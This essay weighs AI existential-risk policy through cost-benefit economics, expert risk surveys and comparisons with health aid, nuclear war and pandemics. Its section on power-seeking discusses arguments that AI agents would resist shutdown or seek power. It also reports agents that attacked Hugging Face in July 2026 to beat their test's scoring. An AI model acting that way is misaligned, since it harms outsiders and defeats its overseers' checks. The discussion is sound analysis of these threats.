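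| Input changed | Less favorable value | Program's worth | More favorable value | Program's worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a statistical life | $7 million | $2.3 trillion | $16.5 million | $5.4 trillion |
| Share of Americans killed | 5 in 9 | $1.8 trillion | Everyone | $3.3 trillion |
| Discount rate, for a benefit ten years away | 7% | $1.7 trillion | 2% | $2.7 trillion |
| Fall in risk | 0.005 points | $0.17 trillion | 0.5 points | $16.5 trillion |

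The fall in risk is the only input that can make the program fail on its own. Its two values, Jones's baseline and Shulman and Thornley's preferred estimate, differ by a factor of 100, whereas the highest and lowest VSL differ by a factor of less than three. The initial risk also matters, but mostly because it limits how far the risk can fall.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, estimate what complete safety from AI would be worth, without considering how effective any spending would be. They compare a future with risky AI to one in which a good outcome is certain but people permanently give up part of their consumption. Even at the low probabilities of disaster that they attribute to Yann LeCun, a planner acting for everyone would give up at least 10% of consumption for that certainty. This estimate can't justify a research budget unless the research would make AI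 completely safe.

When a regulator requires safer cars, it can count deaths before and after. AI researchers can measure only intermediate steps, such as how often a monitor catches a model cheating. Nobody knows how much a better monitor changes the probability of catastrophe. A safety technique could even raise that probability if it also made models more useful and sped up the AI race.

The field could also use only a limited amount of money. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that in 2022 only about 400 people worldwide worked on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their developers intend. Even if there were now 100 times as many, $310 billion a year would come to nearly $8 million per person. A government could spend that much only if most of it went to something other than researchers, such as computing power or payments to companies for slowing down.

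A small program may still make sense. At Jones's baseline, $10 billion would buy only about $4 billion worth of safety, but the program's results would help officials decide whether to spend more. The case for spending hundreds of billions a year is much weaker until somebody can say what the money would do.

### Counting people not yet born

*Longtermism* is the view that improving the long-run future, including the lives of people not yet born, is a key moral priority. It changes the calculation completely. Suppose a government also counted a trillion future people who would never live if humanity died out, and valued each at $10 million. A cut of 0.1 points would then be worth

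0.001 × 1 trillion × $10 million = $10,000 trillion,

or more than 300 years of American GDP.

Shulman and Thornley think this argument goes too far. A government that followed it would have to demand extreme sacrifices from living people for tiny reductions in risk. It might pay researchers large salaries to stay away from slightly dangerous technologies, or build remote colonies whose residents would live in permanent isolation and train to restart civilization. To pay for this, it would raise taxes and cut Social Security, medical care and parks. Most citizens would stop supporting such a government, so a democracy could not sustain the policy. Shulman and Thornley also see moral objections to imposing it.

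They expect longtermists to lose little by accepting the ordinary rule, because the most effective measures already pass it and each further measure reduces the risk by less. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen starts to spread and, if it does, a 10% chance that it destroys civilization, for a total risk of 1%. Halving the first chance lowers the total by 0.5 percentage points, and then halving the second lowers it by only another 0.25.

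Under the ordinary rule, a government would not pay for refuges in which a few survivors could rebuild, because the refuges would save hardly anyone now alive. But citizens may care about humanity's survival for its own sake, and a government can count what they would pay for it. At $5 per American, that is $1.65 billion a year. Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to win such support by persuasion, and not to lobby, even in private, for more than citizens are willing to pay.

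Anyone who gives future people substantial moral weight can reply that this policy spends too little. Future people can't vote or pay taxes, and under this policy they get only what living people choose to give them. In Jones's model, adding a single future generation as large as the present population, with each life worth twice as much, raises the best budget from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. But the same result also supports the policy, because nearly doubling the budget lowers the remaining risk only from 0.67% to 0.56%. Most voters would see that as a poor return, though for someone who counts a trillion future people, the 0.11-point reduction saves over a billion lives in expectation.

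The democratic objection is strongest as a practical point, since a policy that voters soon reverse protects nobody, now or later. It doesn't show that the ordinary rule gives future people enough weight. Voters might also reject what the ordinary rule recommends. Jones reached 15.8% of GDP without counting future generations, and few electorates would accept spending that much.

### Foreigners, taxpayers and the death of everyone

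A calculation that counts only Americans leaves out more than 95% of the people extinction would kill. Shulman and Thornley consider a measure that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious figures, it is too expensive for the United States alone, but a group of countries that shared the cost would gain from it. Each would be tempted, though, to let the others pay. In *Existential AI risk*, a comment on Jones's paper, Chevalier (2025) warns that if the United States restrained its own AI industry, poorer countries with more to gain from quick growth might even take greater risks.

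The rule adds up gains and costs regardless of who gets the gains or bears the costs. Taxpayers or the companies that create the risk could pay for safety research. According to Gilson, Jones has suggested a tax on GPUs, the chips used to train AI models. This would put more of the burden on those who build the largest systems, but it would also raise the cost of harmless work that uses the same chips.

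The cost of slowing AI down includes whatever people lose by waiting. In earlier work summarized in his slides, Jones asked what one-time risk of extinction a person should accept in return for economic growth of 10% a year. For someone fairly averse to risk, the answer was 2% or less, because people who are already rich gain little from more consumption. If AI also halved death rates, even a very cautious person would accept about 25%. People could therefore lose far more from a pause than companies would lose in profits. A research program that doesn't delay AI avoids this loss.

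The VSL may not apply to risk cuts this large. Economists infer it from choices about small risks, often around 1 in 10,000, and a cut of 0.1 percentage points is ten times that size. For a cut of 1 point, the formula gives $100,000 per person, more than a year's average income. For 10 points it gives $1 million, which most people don't have. The larger the cut in risk, the more the formula overstates what people could pay.

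Extinction may also be better or worse than the sum of the individual deaths. Shulman and Thornley suggest that deaths in a catastrophe should count for more than traffic deaths, just as British and American officials have proposed that cancer deaths should. Chevalier points out that governments behave as if deaths in a catastrophe counted for much less. She estimates that the United States spent at most $3 billion over ten years on asteroid defense, and guesses that this halved the risk of a devastating impact. On those figures, the spending implies a value of about $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of the figure she takes from Jones for comparison. Voters were not hostile to the program, since 60% of Americans in a 2023 survey wanted asteroid defense to be NASA's highest priority.

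The low figure may mean that people mind extinction less than economists assume, or, as Chevalier also suggests, that they can't judge very small probabilities. If they can't, low spending on asteroids is a mistake that cost-benefit analysis could correct, and it is weak evidence of what lives are worth. Her result also depends on the guess that the program halved the risk. If it had removed only a twentieth of the risk, the same $3 billion would imply a value of $7.5 million per life, in line with the usual estimates.

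## Whether the risk estimates can guide policy

Shulman and Thornley started from a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe this century, and Jones from a one-time risk of 1%, but neither figure is a measurement. Other published estimates range from about 0.1% to more than 50%, so whether a policy seems worth its cost can depend on which estimate is used.

### The estimates

The best-known figure probably comes from AI Impacts, a group that surveys researchers who have published at leading AI venues. In December 2024 it asked how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3% (Portfolio, *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek*, 2026, a Hungarian news report). In a survey of 2,778 researchers a year earlier, the median answer to that question was 5% (Grace, Stewart and colleagues,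 *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024).

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and *superforecasters*, people with unusually good records of predicting political events. Its latest figures are in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) use a months-long tournament the institute ran in late 2022 as evidence against such forecasts. A team led from MIT questioned 272 experts over three rounds for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* summarizes the results.

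| Who answered, and when | Event | Deadline | Median or typical answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 10% |
| Expert panel, mid-2026, assuming slow AI progress | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | 2% |
| Expert panel, mid-2026, assuming rapid AI progress | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | 10% |
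| AI experts in the tournament, late 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament, late 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| 272 experts, late 2025 | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or vast damage to democracy or privacy | 2030 | Above 10% for 18 of 24 types of AI risk |

Some people who build AI give much higher figures. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, puts the chance of extinction at about 50%, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). Hinton told the BBC that 10% within a decade "doesn't seem unreasonable," according to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* Dario Amodei has given a one in four chance that things go "really, really badly," which could cover much besides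 extinction. LeCun thinks fears of an AI takeover are overblown. These people are not a random sample of the field. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Irving spoke in a series of interviews whose makers admit that mostly people with something to say agreed to take part.

### Why they differ so much

Much of the spread comes from asking about different events. At a value of a statistical life of $10 million, a $100 billion loss equals 10,000 deaths, so an event could count as a catastrophe for the 272 experts and be tiny by the Forecasting Research Institute's standard. People tend to overlook these differences in political debate. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns against building superintelligence, gives the researchers' median view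 as "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all." But the question the researchers answered covered disempowerment as well as extinction.

Researchers' estimates vary with the wording of the question, even when the event stays the same. IFLScience's *Many artificial intelligence researchers think there's a chance AI could destroy humanity* reports that in the 2023 survey, the share who gave more than a 10% chance ranged from 41.2% to 51.4% depending on the phrasing. Answers about dates vary more. In 2024 the researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but they did not give even odds that every occupation could be automated until 2098. Because their answers to two such similar questions differ by 56 years, their estimates of extinction risk are probably not based on a precise model.

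The mix of people who replied may also have biased the survey's estimates, either up or down. Only about 10% of the researchers AI Impacts invited took part, and worried people may have been more likely to answer. But the survey's organizers think it underrepresents staff at frontier companies, who now publish less, and some of the highest estimates come from those companies.

Still, everyone in the tournament was asked the same questions, and the AI experts' median estimate for the chance of extinction was eight times the superforecasters'. The institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 and the skeptical group 0.12%. More discussion doesn't seem to settle the disagreement. Few people had changed their minds during the tournament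 either, although the organizers paid them for persuading others.

### The case against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not base policy on any of these figures. They see three ways a forecaster could justify a probability to a skeptic, and think none of them works for human extinction caused by AI.

Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, whom statisticians call a *reference class*. Extinction by AI has no such class. Forecasters have tried using animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but neither shows whether people could lose control of a superintelligence. A good theory can sometimes make up for missing cases. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid destroy a civilization, but they have counted thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls with size, so they can estimate how often larger ones occur.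 Nobody has a comparable theory of how technology and governance will develop.

The remaining basis for an estimate is personal judgment, which a forecaster might defend with a good record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor dispute this defense with a thought experiment in which two forecasters know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, and the other reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. The first is more accurate, but it would take about 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure of seeing the difference in their scores under one common scoring rule, and a trillion under another. So we can't tell from even an excellent record on elections whether a forecaster's 1% for extinction should really be one in a million.

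They also argue on political grounds that a government must justify restricting people's freedom, and that it shouldn't act on a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. They conclude that the burden of proof falls on those who want restrictions.

This argument is a strong reason not to treat 3% or 10% as a measurement, but a much weaker reason to think the risk is low. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the forecasts are far too high, and they claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. One reader pointed out beneath the essay that this claim has no reference class either.

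Dropping the numbers would also make claims about risk harder to interpret. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. One official could take that phrase to mean 2% and another 40%. Numbers reduce this problem but don't remove it. When Lina Khan chaired the Federal Trade Commission, she called herself an optimist because she put the risk at only 15%, but the figure at least let other people see what she meant. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus, adds that stated probabilities let people track who predicts AI progress well. This works for near-term events. For example, the institute's experts expect Americans to report $25 billion in cybercrime losses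 to the FBI for 2026 if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid, and anyone can soon check those forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor also favor forecasts of this kind, though success at them wouldn't prove much about extinction.

Another reader of their essay raised perhaps the most practical difficulty, which is that we can't estimate the risk from AI by assuming nobody acts, as we can with asteroids. AI exists only because people build it, and companies make it more controllable partly because customers want that. A probability of AI catastrophe therefore means little until the forecaster says what companies and governments will do. Williams states such a condition, and the expert panel separates slow from rapid progress, but a legislature considering a particular law needs forecasts of the risk with and without it.

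### Whether AI would seek power

One can also judge the risk by the reasons for expecting it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines a leading argument for loss of control, in a version by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. It claims that by 2070:

1. Developers will be able to build powerful AI agents at a reasonable cost.
2. They will have strong incentives to do so.
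3. Agents with the right goals will be much harder to build than agents with wrong goals that still look attractive to use.
4. Some agents with wrong goals will seek power over people.
5. This will grow until humanity has lost all its power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Moderate disagreements about the steps lead to large disagreements about the conclusion because the probabilities are multiplied. Someone who assigns each of the six steps a probability of 80%, assuming the earlier ones hold, gets 26% for the conclusion, while someone who assigns each 50% gets 1.6%.

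Thorstad challenges *instrumental convergence*, the idea used to support steps 3 and 4. It holds that agents with very different goals will all pursue power, because power helps with almost any goal. He accepts that power is useful, but the argument depends on the much stronger claim that agents would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

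Supporters of the stronger claim often point to training errors. Researchers once rewarded an agent for minimizing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Thorstad replies that an agent can have slightly wrong goals, such as valuing green tea too highly, without threatening anyone. He also thinks language models understand instructions far better than such simple systems did. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up cancer research, and it refused for sensible moral reasons.

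Other supporters rely on a theorem by the AI researcher Alexander Turner and colleagues. In a simple case, an agent can shut down or stay on, and staying on lets it reach either of two further states. If someone shuffled the values of the three outcomes at random, the best one would require staying on two times out of three. The share rises as staying on gives the agent more options, so "most" agents would resist shutdown. Thorstad objects that training doesn't shuffle values. There are many more ways to harm an old woman at a crossing than to help her, but this doesn't make a decent person likely to harm her. He also imagines replacing the off switch with a huge closed network of harmless states, in which the agent counts sheep forever. By the same reasoning, most agents would go there. He concludes that either the danger has an easy fix or the number of options is a poor guide to what agents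 will do.

His answer to the theorem is convincing, but his answer about language models is less convincing, because a model can explain why an act is wrong and still do it. SMARTmania reports that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did so mainly to find out how their test's scoring worked and to beat it. They harmed an outsider in pursuit of a narrow goal, which supports step 3 and a mild form of step 4. The attack is not evidence that agents seek lasting power over people, and it provides almost no evidence about step 5.

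Thorstad concludes that doubts about AI risk may make poverty, global health and climate change relatively more attractive causes. The size of this effect depends on the kind of AI risk, because his objections apply to loss of control but not to misuse, such as using AI to design pathogens. Suppose the total risk is 3%, with 2 percentage points from loss of control and 1 from misuse. A reader who finds Thorstad persuasive and divides the loss-of-control risk by ten still has a total of 1.2%. Research on controlling superintelligence would then be worth a tenth as much, and might well be a worse use of money than malaria nets, but screening DNA orders for dangerous sequences would be worth as much as before.

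### Acting without an agreed number

Governments have prepared for nuclear war for decades without agreeing on its probability. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that the tournament's superforecasters put the probability of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 4% and that of an AI catastrophe at 2.13%. Nobody can check either figure. But everyone agrees on how nuclear weapons kill people, while experts disagree about whether a superintelligence would want to. The nuclear comparison therefore supports action against AI-assisted weapons or attacks on power grids better than it supports action against a rogue superintelligence.

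Most of the national security experts surveyed for the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they would accept for the sake of American leadership in AI. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, supported the survey.

When the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts to estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe, some said they knew too little to do so, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. A scientist can reasonably decline to answer, but an official who lets a company release a model has in effect judged the risk to be small enough, with or without a numerical estimate.

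### Three ways to decide

Suppose an AI catastrophe would kill a tenth of Americans, or 33 million people, a loss of $330 trillion if the value of a statistical life is $10 million. A government can do nothing new, require testing of frontier models, or halt their development for ten years. In this invented example, testing costs $100 billion and removes a fifth of the risk, while the halt costs $10 trillion in lost growth and removes nine-tenths of it. The table adds each policy's cost to the value of the expected deaths that remain, in trillions of dollars.

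| Policy | If the ten-year risk is 0.01% | If it is 1% | If it is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 0.03 | 3.3 | 33.0 |
| Testing | 0.13 | 2.7 | 26.5 |
| Halt | 10.0 | 10.3 | 13.3 |

*Expected value*, the rule behind cost-benefit analysis, weights each column by how likely it is. With weights of 60%, 30% and 10%, the average risk is 1.3%, and testing has a total cost of $3.5 trillion, compared with $4.3 trillion for doing nothing and $10.4 trillion for the halt. These answers are exact, but they depend on weights nobody can check. With weights of 30%, 30% and 40%, the halt has the lowest total cost by a small margin.

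The average can also depend mostly on an unlikely column. In the first case, the risk is probably only 0.01%, but more than three-quarters of the expected deaths come from the 10% column. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, calls such averages misleading and thinks the true risk is more likely than not below 3%. The average is still the right figure for a government that has to choose now, because it includes the unlikely column, where most of the expected deaths are. But its dependence on that column is a good reason to pay for research that could rule a column out.

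Expected value becomes a poor guide to policy once a government counts the trillion future people of the longtermist calculation. A project that lowers the risk of extinction by one in a billion is then worth $10 billion. Anyone could claim such an effect for almost any project, nobody could disprove it, and such projects would soon take up most of the budget. Counting only living Americans mostly solves the problem, because the same project is then worth $3.3 million. Ignoring all tiny probabilities is a worse solution, because a thousand decisions that each add a one-in-a-million risk together add 0.1%.

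A precautionary government looks only at each policy's worst column and picks the least bad. It would choose the halt, whose worst result is a loss of $13.3 trillion. This rule doesn't require weighting the columns, but it would choose the halt even if the 10% column had one chance in a billion of being right. The choice is also easy to reverse by adding another disaster. If a new column gives the halt a 10% chance of causing an equally deadly war with a rival, the halt's worst result becomes a loss of $43 trillion and the rule picks testing.

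Narayanan and Kapoor prefer measures that suit a wide range of risks and help even if the risk is negligible. Testing nearly meets this standard. It costs at most about $0.1 trillion more than doing nothing and saves $6.5 trillion if the risk is high, whereas the halt loses heavily in two of the three columns. To meet the standard fully, testing would need to bring about $10 billion a year in other benefits. That is nearly half the cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2025, so a cheaper program might be needed.

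This approach can leave a large danger mostly in place. If the risk is 10%, testing is $13 trillion worse than the halt. The reader who objected that uncertainty cuts both ways asked why policies shouldn't also have to do well if the risk is high. A government that shared this concern might try to minimize its largest possible regret, the gap between its choice and the best one in hindsight. That gap is at most $10 trillion for the halt and $13 trillion for testing, so under this version of the rule the government would choose the halt.

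### How high the risk must be for each policy

A risk researcher commenting on cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's newsletter suggests first working out how high the risk would have to be to change a given decision. People can then argue about whether the risk is above or below that level, which is easier than agreeing on its exact size.

The next table does this for four policies, again with invented costs and effects. The last column gives the ten-year risk above which each policy is better than the milder one in the row above. Incident reporting is compared with doing nothing. Licensing costs $0.9 trillion more than testing and removes 20 percentage points more of the risk, so its threshold is 0.9 ÷ (0.2 × 330), or about 1.4%.

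| Policy | Cost | Share of risk removed | Risk needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | $1 billion | 1% | 0.03% |
| Testing | $100 billion | 20% | 0.16% |
| Licensing | $1 trillion | 40% | 1.4% |
| Halt | $10 trillion | 90% | 5.5% |

If AI progress is slow, the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert puts the chance of a catastrophe of this size by 2050 at 1%, or about 0.4% per decade. That is enough to justify testing but not licensing. If progress is rapid, the estimate is 5%, or about 2% per decade, which is enough to justify licensing but not a halt.

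If the catastrophe would kill everyone, the loss is ten times larger, and the risk needed to justify each policy falls to a tenth. Hinton's estimate of 10% within a decade would then be many times the level needed to justify a halt. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% by 2100, about 0.05% per decade, would still justify testing. So people who disagree widely about the danger could agree on reporting and testing, and their disagreement matters mainly for licensing and a halt. Someone who puts the risk at one in a million would reject all four policies unless the policies had other benefits.

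A halt might also remove less of the risk than assumed in the table. If foreign developers carried on and the halt removed only 30% of the risk, licensing would cost less and remove more of the risk, so no risk estimate, however high, would justify the halt.

A government can decide in stages. It could begin with reporting and testing and set out in advance which findings would lead to licensing or a halt, such as evidence that a model evades its monitors or gives real help with a pathogen. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise want policymaking to respond faster to new evidence. The plan works only if a serious warning comes before the catastrophe, and the institute's forecasters also disagreed about whether one would. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity.

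## How AI risk compares with health, poverty and security

An AI testing program can be worth its cost and still be a poor use of money, because the same sum might save more lives elsewhere. Money spent on testing can't go to vaccines, poverty relief or defense, so a government has to rank these goals as well as judge each one separately.

### Why the next dollar matters

Charity researchers often compare problems by their *scale* (how much harm they do), *tractability* (how much of the harm extra effort would remove) and *neglectedness* (how little effort they get already). Together these give the good that additional money would do:

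deaths prevented per dollar = deaths × share prevented by 1% more spending ÷ cost of 1% more spending.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI has a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people over the next decade. That is 80 million expected deaths, or 8 million a year. Suppose also that the world spends $1 billion a year on prevention, and that spending 1% more, or $10 million, would remove one ten-thousandth of the annual risk. The extra money would prevent 800 expected deaths at $12,500 each. If the world already spent $10 billion a year and 1% more had the same effect, the extra spending would be $100 million and preventing each death would cost $125,000, even though the danger was just as large.

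Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, which on these figures makes it 13 times smaller than the AI problem. But preventive medicine given to children in the malaria season saves a life for about $4,000, according to *Our Top Charities* (2025), a list from GiveWell, an American organization that searches for the most cost-effective charities. Money spent on malaria therefore does more good, at least at first.

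Neglectedness can also mislead, because a small budget may mean either that cheap opportunities remain or that nobody knows how to use more money. Anyone with a good direct estimate of the cost per life saved can ignore neglectedness, since that estimate already reflects it.

### What it costs to save a life

GiveWell estimates that its four top programs saved a life for between $3,500 and $5,500, based on grants made from 2022 to 2024. The programs provide malaria medicine, mosquito nets, vitamin A supplements and small payments to parents who have their babies vaccinated. A net costs about $6, but saving one life takes about 900 nets, or $5,500, because most of the children who sleep under them would have survived anyway. GiveWell (2017) warns against fundraising claims that overlook this, such as the claim that a $10 net saves a life.

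For AI, the table counts only people alive now and assumes that a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion of them. The $400 billion program is the same size as Shulman and Thornley's package against pandemics, nuclear war and AI.

| Program | Assumed fall in risk | Expected deaths prevented | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 billion, at Shulman and Thornley's preferred estimate | 0.5 points | 40 million | $10,000 |
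| $400 billion, at their cautious estimate | 0.1 points | 8 million | $50,000 |
| $400 billion, at Jones's baseline | 0.005 points | 400,000 | $1 million |
| $100 million, at the effect needed to match health programs | 0.00025 points | 20,000 | $5,000 |

The large program costs more per life than GiveWell's charities on every one of these estimates. Its supporters could reply, almost certainly correctly, that health charities can't absorb $400 billion at their present prices. According to its *Metrics Report 2025*, GiveWell directed $427 million to charities in the year to January 2026, about a thousandth as much. At $5,000 per life, $400 billion would save 80 million people over ten years. Programs for young children couldn't save that many, because about 4.3 million children under five die each year in low-income and lower-middle-income countries, or 43 million in ten years at that rate.

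This reply doesn't put the AI program ahead, however. Health programs could match its 8 million expected lives by saving fewer than one in five of those children, even if they spent $50,000 on each. Costs would rise as the cheapest opportunities ran out, but the average cost per life saved would have to reach ten times its present level before the AI program saved as many expected lives. If the AI program lowered the risk by 0.5 points, the average would only have to double.

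The $100 million program comes closer to matching a health charity, but to do so it must lower the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 400,000. If the risk over the next decade is 1%, that means removing 1/4,000 of it. If the risk is 0.05%, close to the superforecasters' estimate, it means removing 1/200. A few good research projects might achieve that, or they might have no effect.

Trials have shown that bed nets and malaria medicine work, but any figure for how much an AI program reduces risk, large or small, is an assumption. Donors and officials who pick the most promising of many rough estimates are likely to be somewhat disappointed, because the best-looking estimate often has the largest error in its favor. They could reasonably require an AI program to look several times better than a health charity before preferring it.

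### Whose lives a government counts

The comparison gives equal weight to a child in Niger and an adult in Ohio, which few governments do. An American government that counted only its own 330 million citizens would credit the $400 billion program with saving 330,000 lives at about $1.2 million each, far below the roughly $10 million it is willing to pay to prevent a death at home. Malaria nets in Africa would save almost no Americans.

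Two voters who agree about AI can therefore rank it differently. One who cares only about compatriots should prefer the AI program to foreign health aid, while one who counts everyone equally should usually prefer the aid. Ignoring discounting, the American lives saved would justify the cost of the $10 billion program that Shulman and Thornley propose if it lowered the risk by 0.0003 percentage points. To save lives as cheaply as the best health charities, the program would have to lower the risk by 0.025 points, about 80 times as much.

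Governments have been spending less on people abroad. In early 2025, cuts to foreign aid halted health projects through stop-work orders and frozen payments. GiveWell made 25 grants totaling $53 million to fill urgent gaps, with more than half of the money going to malaria prevention. If a government withdrew $1 billion from programs as good as GiveWell's best, about 200,000 more people would die. The average aid program probably saves fewer lives per dollar, so multiplying this figure by the size of the cuts would probably overstate the deaths.

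### Defense, nuclear war and pandemics

Defense budgets are much larger than any of these. The United States spends more than $800 billion a year on its military, equivalent to GiveWell's $427 million about every five hours. Shulman and Thornley's package would provide about $31 billion a year for pandemic defenses and at most $1 billion for AI.

Nobody can say how many lives another submarine saves, because it is supposed to deter wars and we can't count the deaths in a war that didn't happen. Defense spending therefore rests on much the same kind of judgment as AI safety spending, and people who reject AI safety programs for lack of measured results should be uneasy about much of the defense budget too. This doesn't show that AI safety deserves as much money as defense. The useful comparison is between the next billion dollars for AI safety and the least valuable billion now spent on defense.

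Preventing AI catastrophe also competes for priority with preventing other catastrophes. For the coming century, Toby Ord estimated a 10% chance that AI permanently destroys humanity's prospects and a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war, but he put the chance that nuclear war does such permanent damage at only 0.1%, as Shulman and Thornley note. If the AI catastrophe killed all 8 billion people and a nuclear war killed 5.5 billion, mostly through famine, the expected deaths would be 800 million from AI and 275 million from nuclear war. By these estimates, AI is about three times as large a problem for people alive now, and 100 times as large for someone who cares mainly about humanity's long-run survival.

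The evidence is better for nuclear war than for AI catastrophe. Nuclear weapons exist, and their history includes false alarms, accidents and the Cuban Missile Crisis. Shulman and Thornley cite estimates that put the yearly chance of a nuclear war between the United States and Russia at between 0.02% and 0.5%. That range is still wide, and researchers also disagree about how far smoke from burning cities would cool the planet and ruin harvests. A government that gives weight mainly to people alive today therefore has no strong reason to put AI above nuclear war, and should choose between them by comparing the cost of reducing each risk.

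Forecasts on the site Metaculus imply a 7.6% chance that, by 2100, an engineered pathogen will cause the world's population to fall by at least a tenth within five years. Part of this danger may come from AI, so adding the estimates for engineered pandemics and AI could count some deaths twice.

### Why catastrophes can't always be judged one at a time

*Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows with a simple example that a government might be wrong to prevent all of several catastrophes, even if preventing each one on its own would be worth the cost.

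In this example, two disasters are certain to strike at a future date, and each would halve consumption. People can prevent either one by giving up 35% of their consumption both now and at that date. Consumption, *c*, starts at 1. Well-being at each date is −1/*c*, so a given loss hurts more when people are poorer. Well-being counts equally at both dates.

| Choice | Consumption now | Consumption later | Total well-being |
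|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| Prevent one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Prevent both | 0.4225 | 0.4225 | −4.73 |

The best choice is to prevent exactly one of the two disasters. People would give up as much as 40% of their consumption to prevent either one while the other still threatened, so each project looks worthwhile at a cost of 35%. But they would give up only 60% to prevent both. Once they have paid for one project they are poorer, and preventing the remaining disaster is worth only a third of what they have left, which is less than it would cost.

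The threat of another disaster also makes prevention more valuable. If only one disaster threatened, preventing it would be worth 33% of consumption, too little to justify a cost of 35%. If two threatened, people would expect to be poorer later, so they would value future consumption more and should pay the 35% to prevent one of them.

A government also cannot simply start with the best project and work down the list. In another of Martin and Pindyck's examples, society faces one large catastrophe and two smaller ones. The best policy is to prevent only the two smaller ones, because preventing both costs little more than preventing the large one and brings a larger benefit. Yet if society could prevent only one, it should choose the large one, and preventing all three would be better than preventing the large one alone.

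Martin and Pindyck also made rough estimates for seven real dangers, not including AI. In their calculations, a moderately risk-averse society should prevent a mega-virus, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods and storms, but not earthquakes or a climate catastrophe. A strongly risk-averse society should prevent the climate catastrophe, but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes. Because they call several of their inputs speculative, how easily the lists change matters more than which dangers are on them.

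These complications matter only when the projects take up a sizable part of the economy. Shulman and Thornley's package would cost about 0.13% of American GDP a year, so the usual comparison of benefit and cost works well for it. The comparison works less well for Jones's best budget of 15.8%, because he calculates it as if AI were the only catastrophe to prevent. A country that spent that much would be noticeably poorer and should reconsider how much to spend on pandemics and climate change. The same is true of a halt that cost trillions in lost growth, and can be true of many small projects if their combined cost is large.

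A risk of extinction from one cause makes preventing other catastrophes less valuable. The risk of a disaster that halves consumption has the opposite effect, because the survivors would be poorer and value protection more. If there is a 10% chance that a nuclear war would kill everyone anyway, preventing an AI catastrophe saves 10% fewer lives in expectation, so reducing the nuclear risk would make AI safety slightly more valuable.

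### What it costs to wait for AI's benefits

Safety research needn't slow AI, but a pause or a speed limit would, and people might die waiting for cures. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) uses an economic model to argue that cautious people should accept little risk of extinction for faster growth alone, but much more if AI also cut death rates. In *‘The AI Dilemma’*, Houlden (2024) extends the model to an economy that also grows without AI. This weakens the case for accepting a high risk, since people would become richer anyway.

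The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has long written about the dangers of superintelligence, makes a stronger case for speed. About 170,000 people die every day, and his *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares humanity to a heart patient who will die without a dangerous operation. The patient may die in surgery, but waiting for a better surgeon is also risky.

His simplest model gives the average person 40 more years of life without superintelligence. If superintelligence goes well, new medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching it raises life expectancy when

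(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

or when *x* is below about 97%. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

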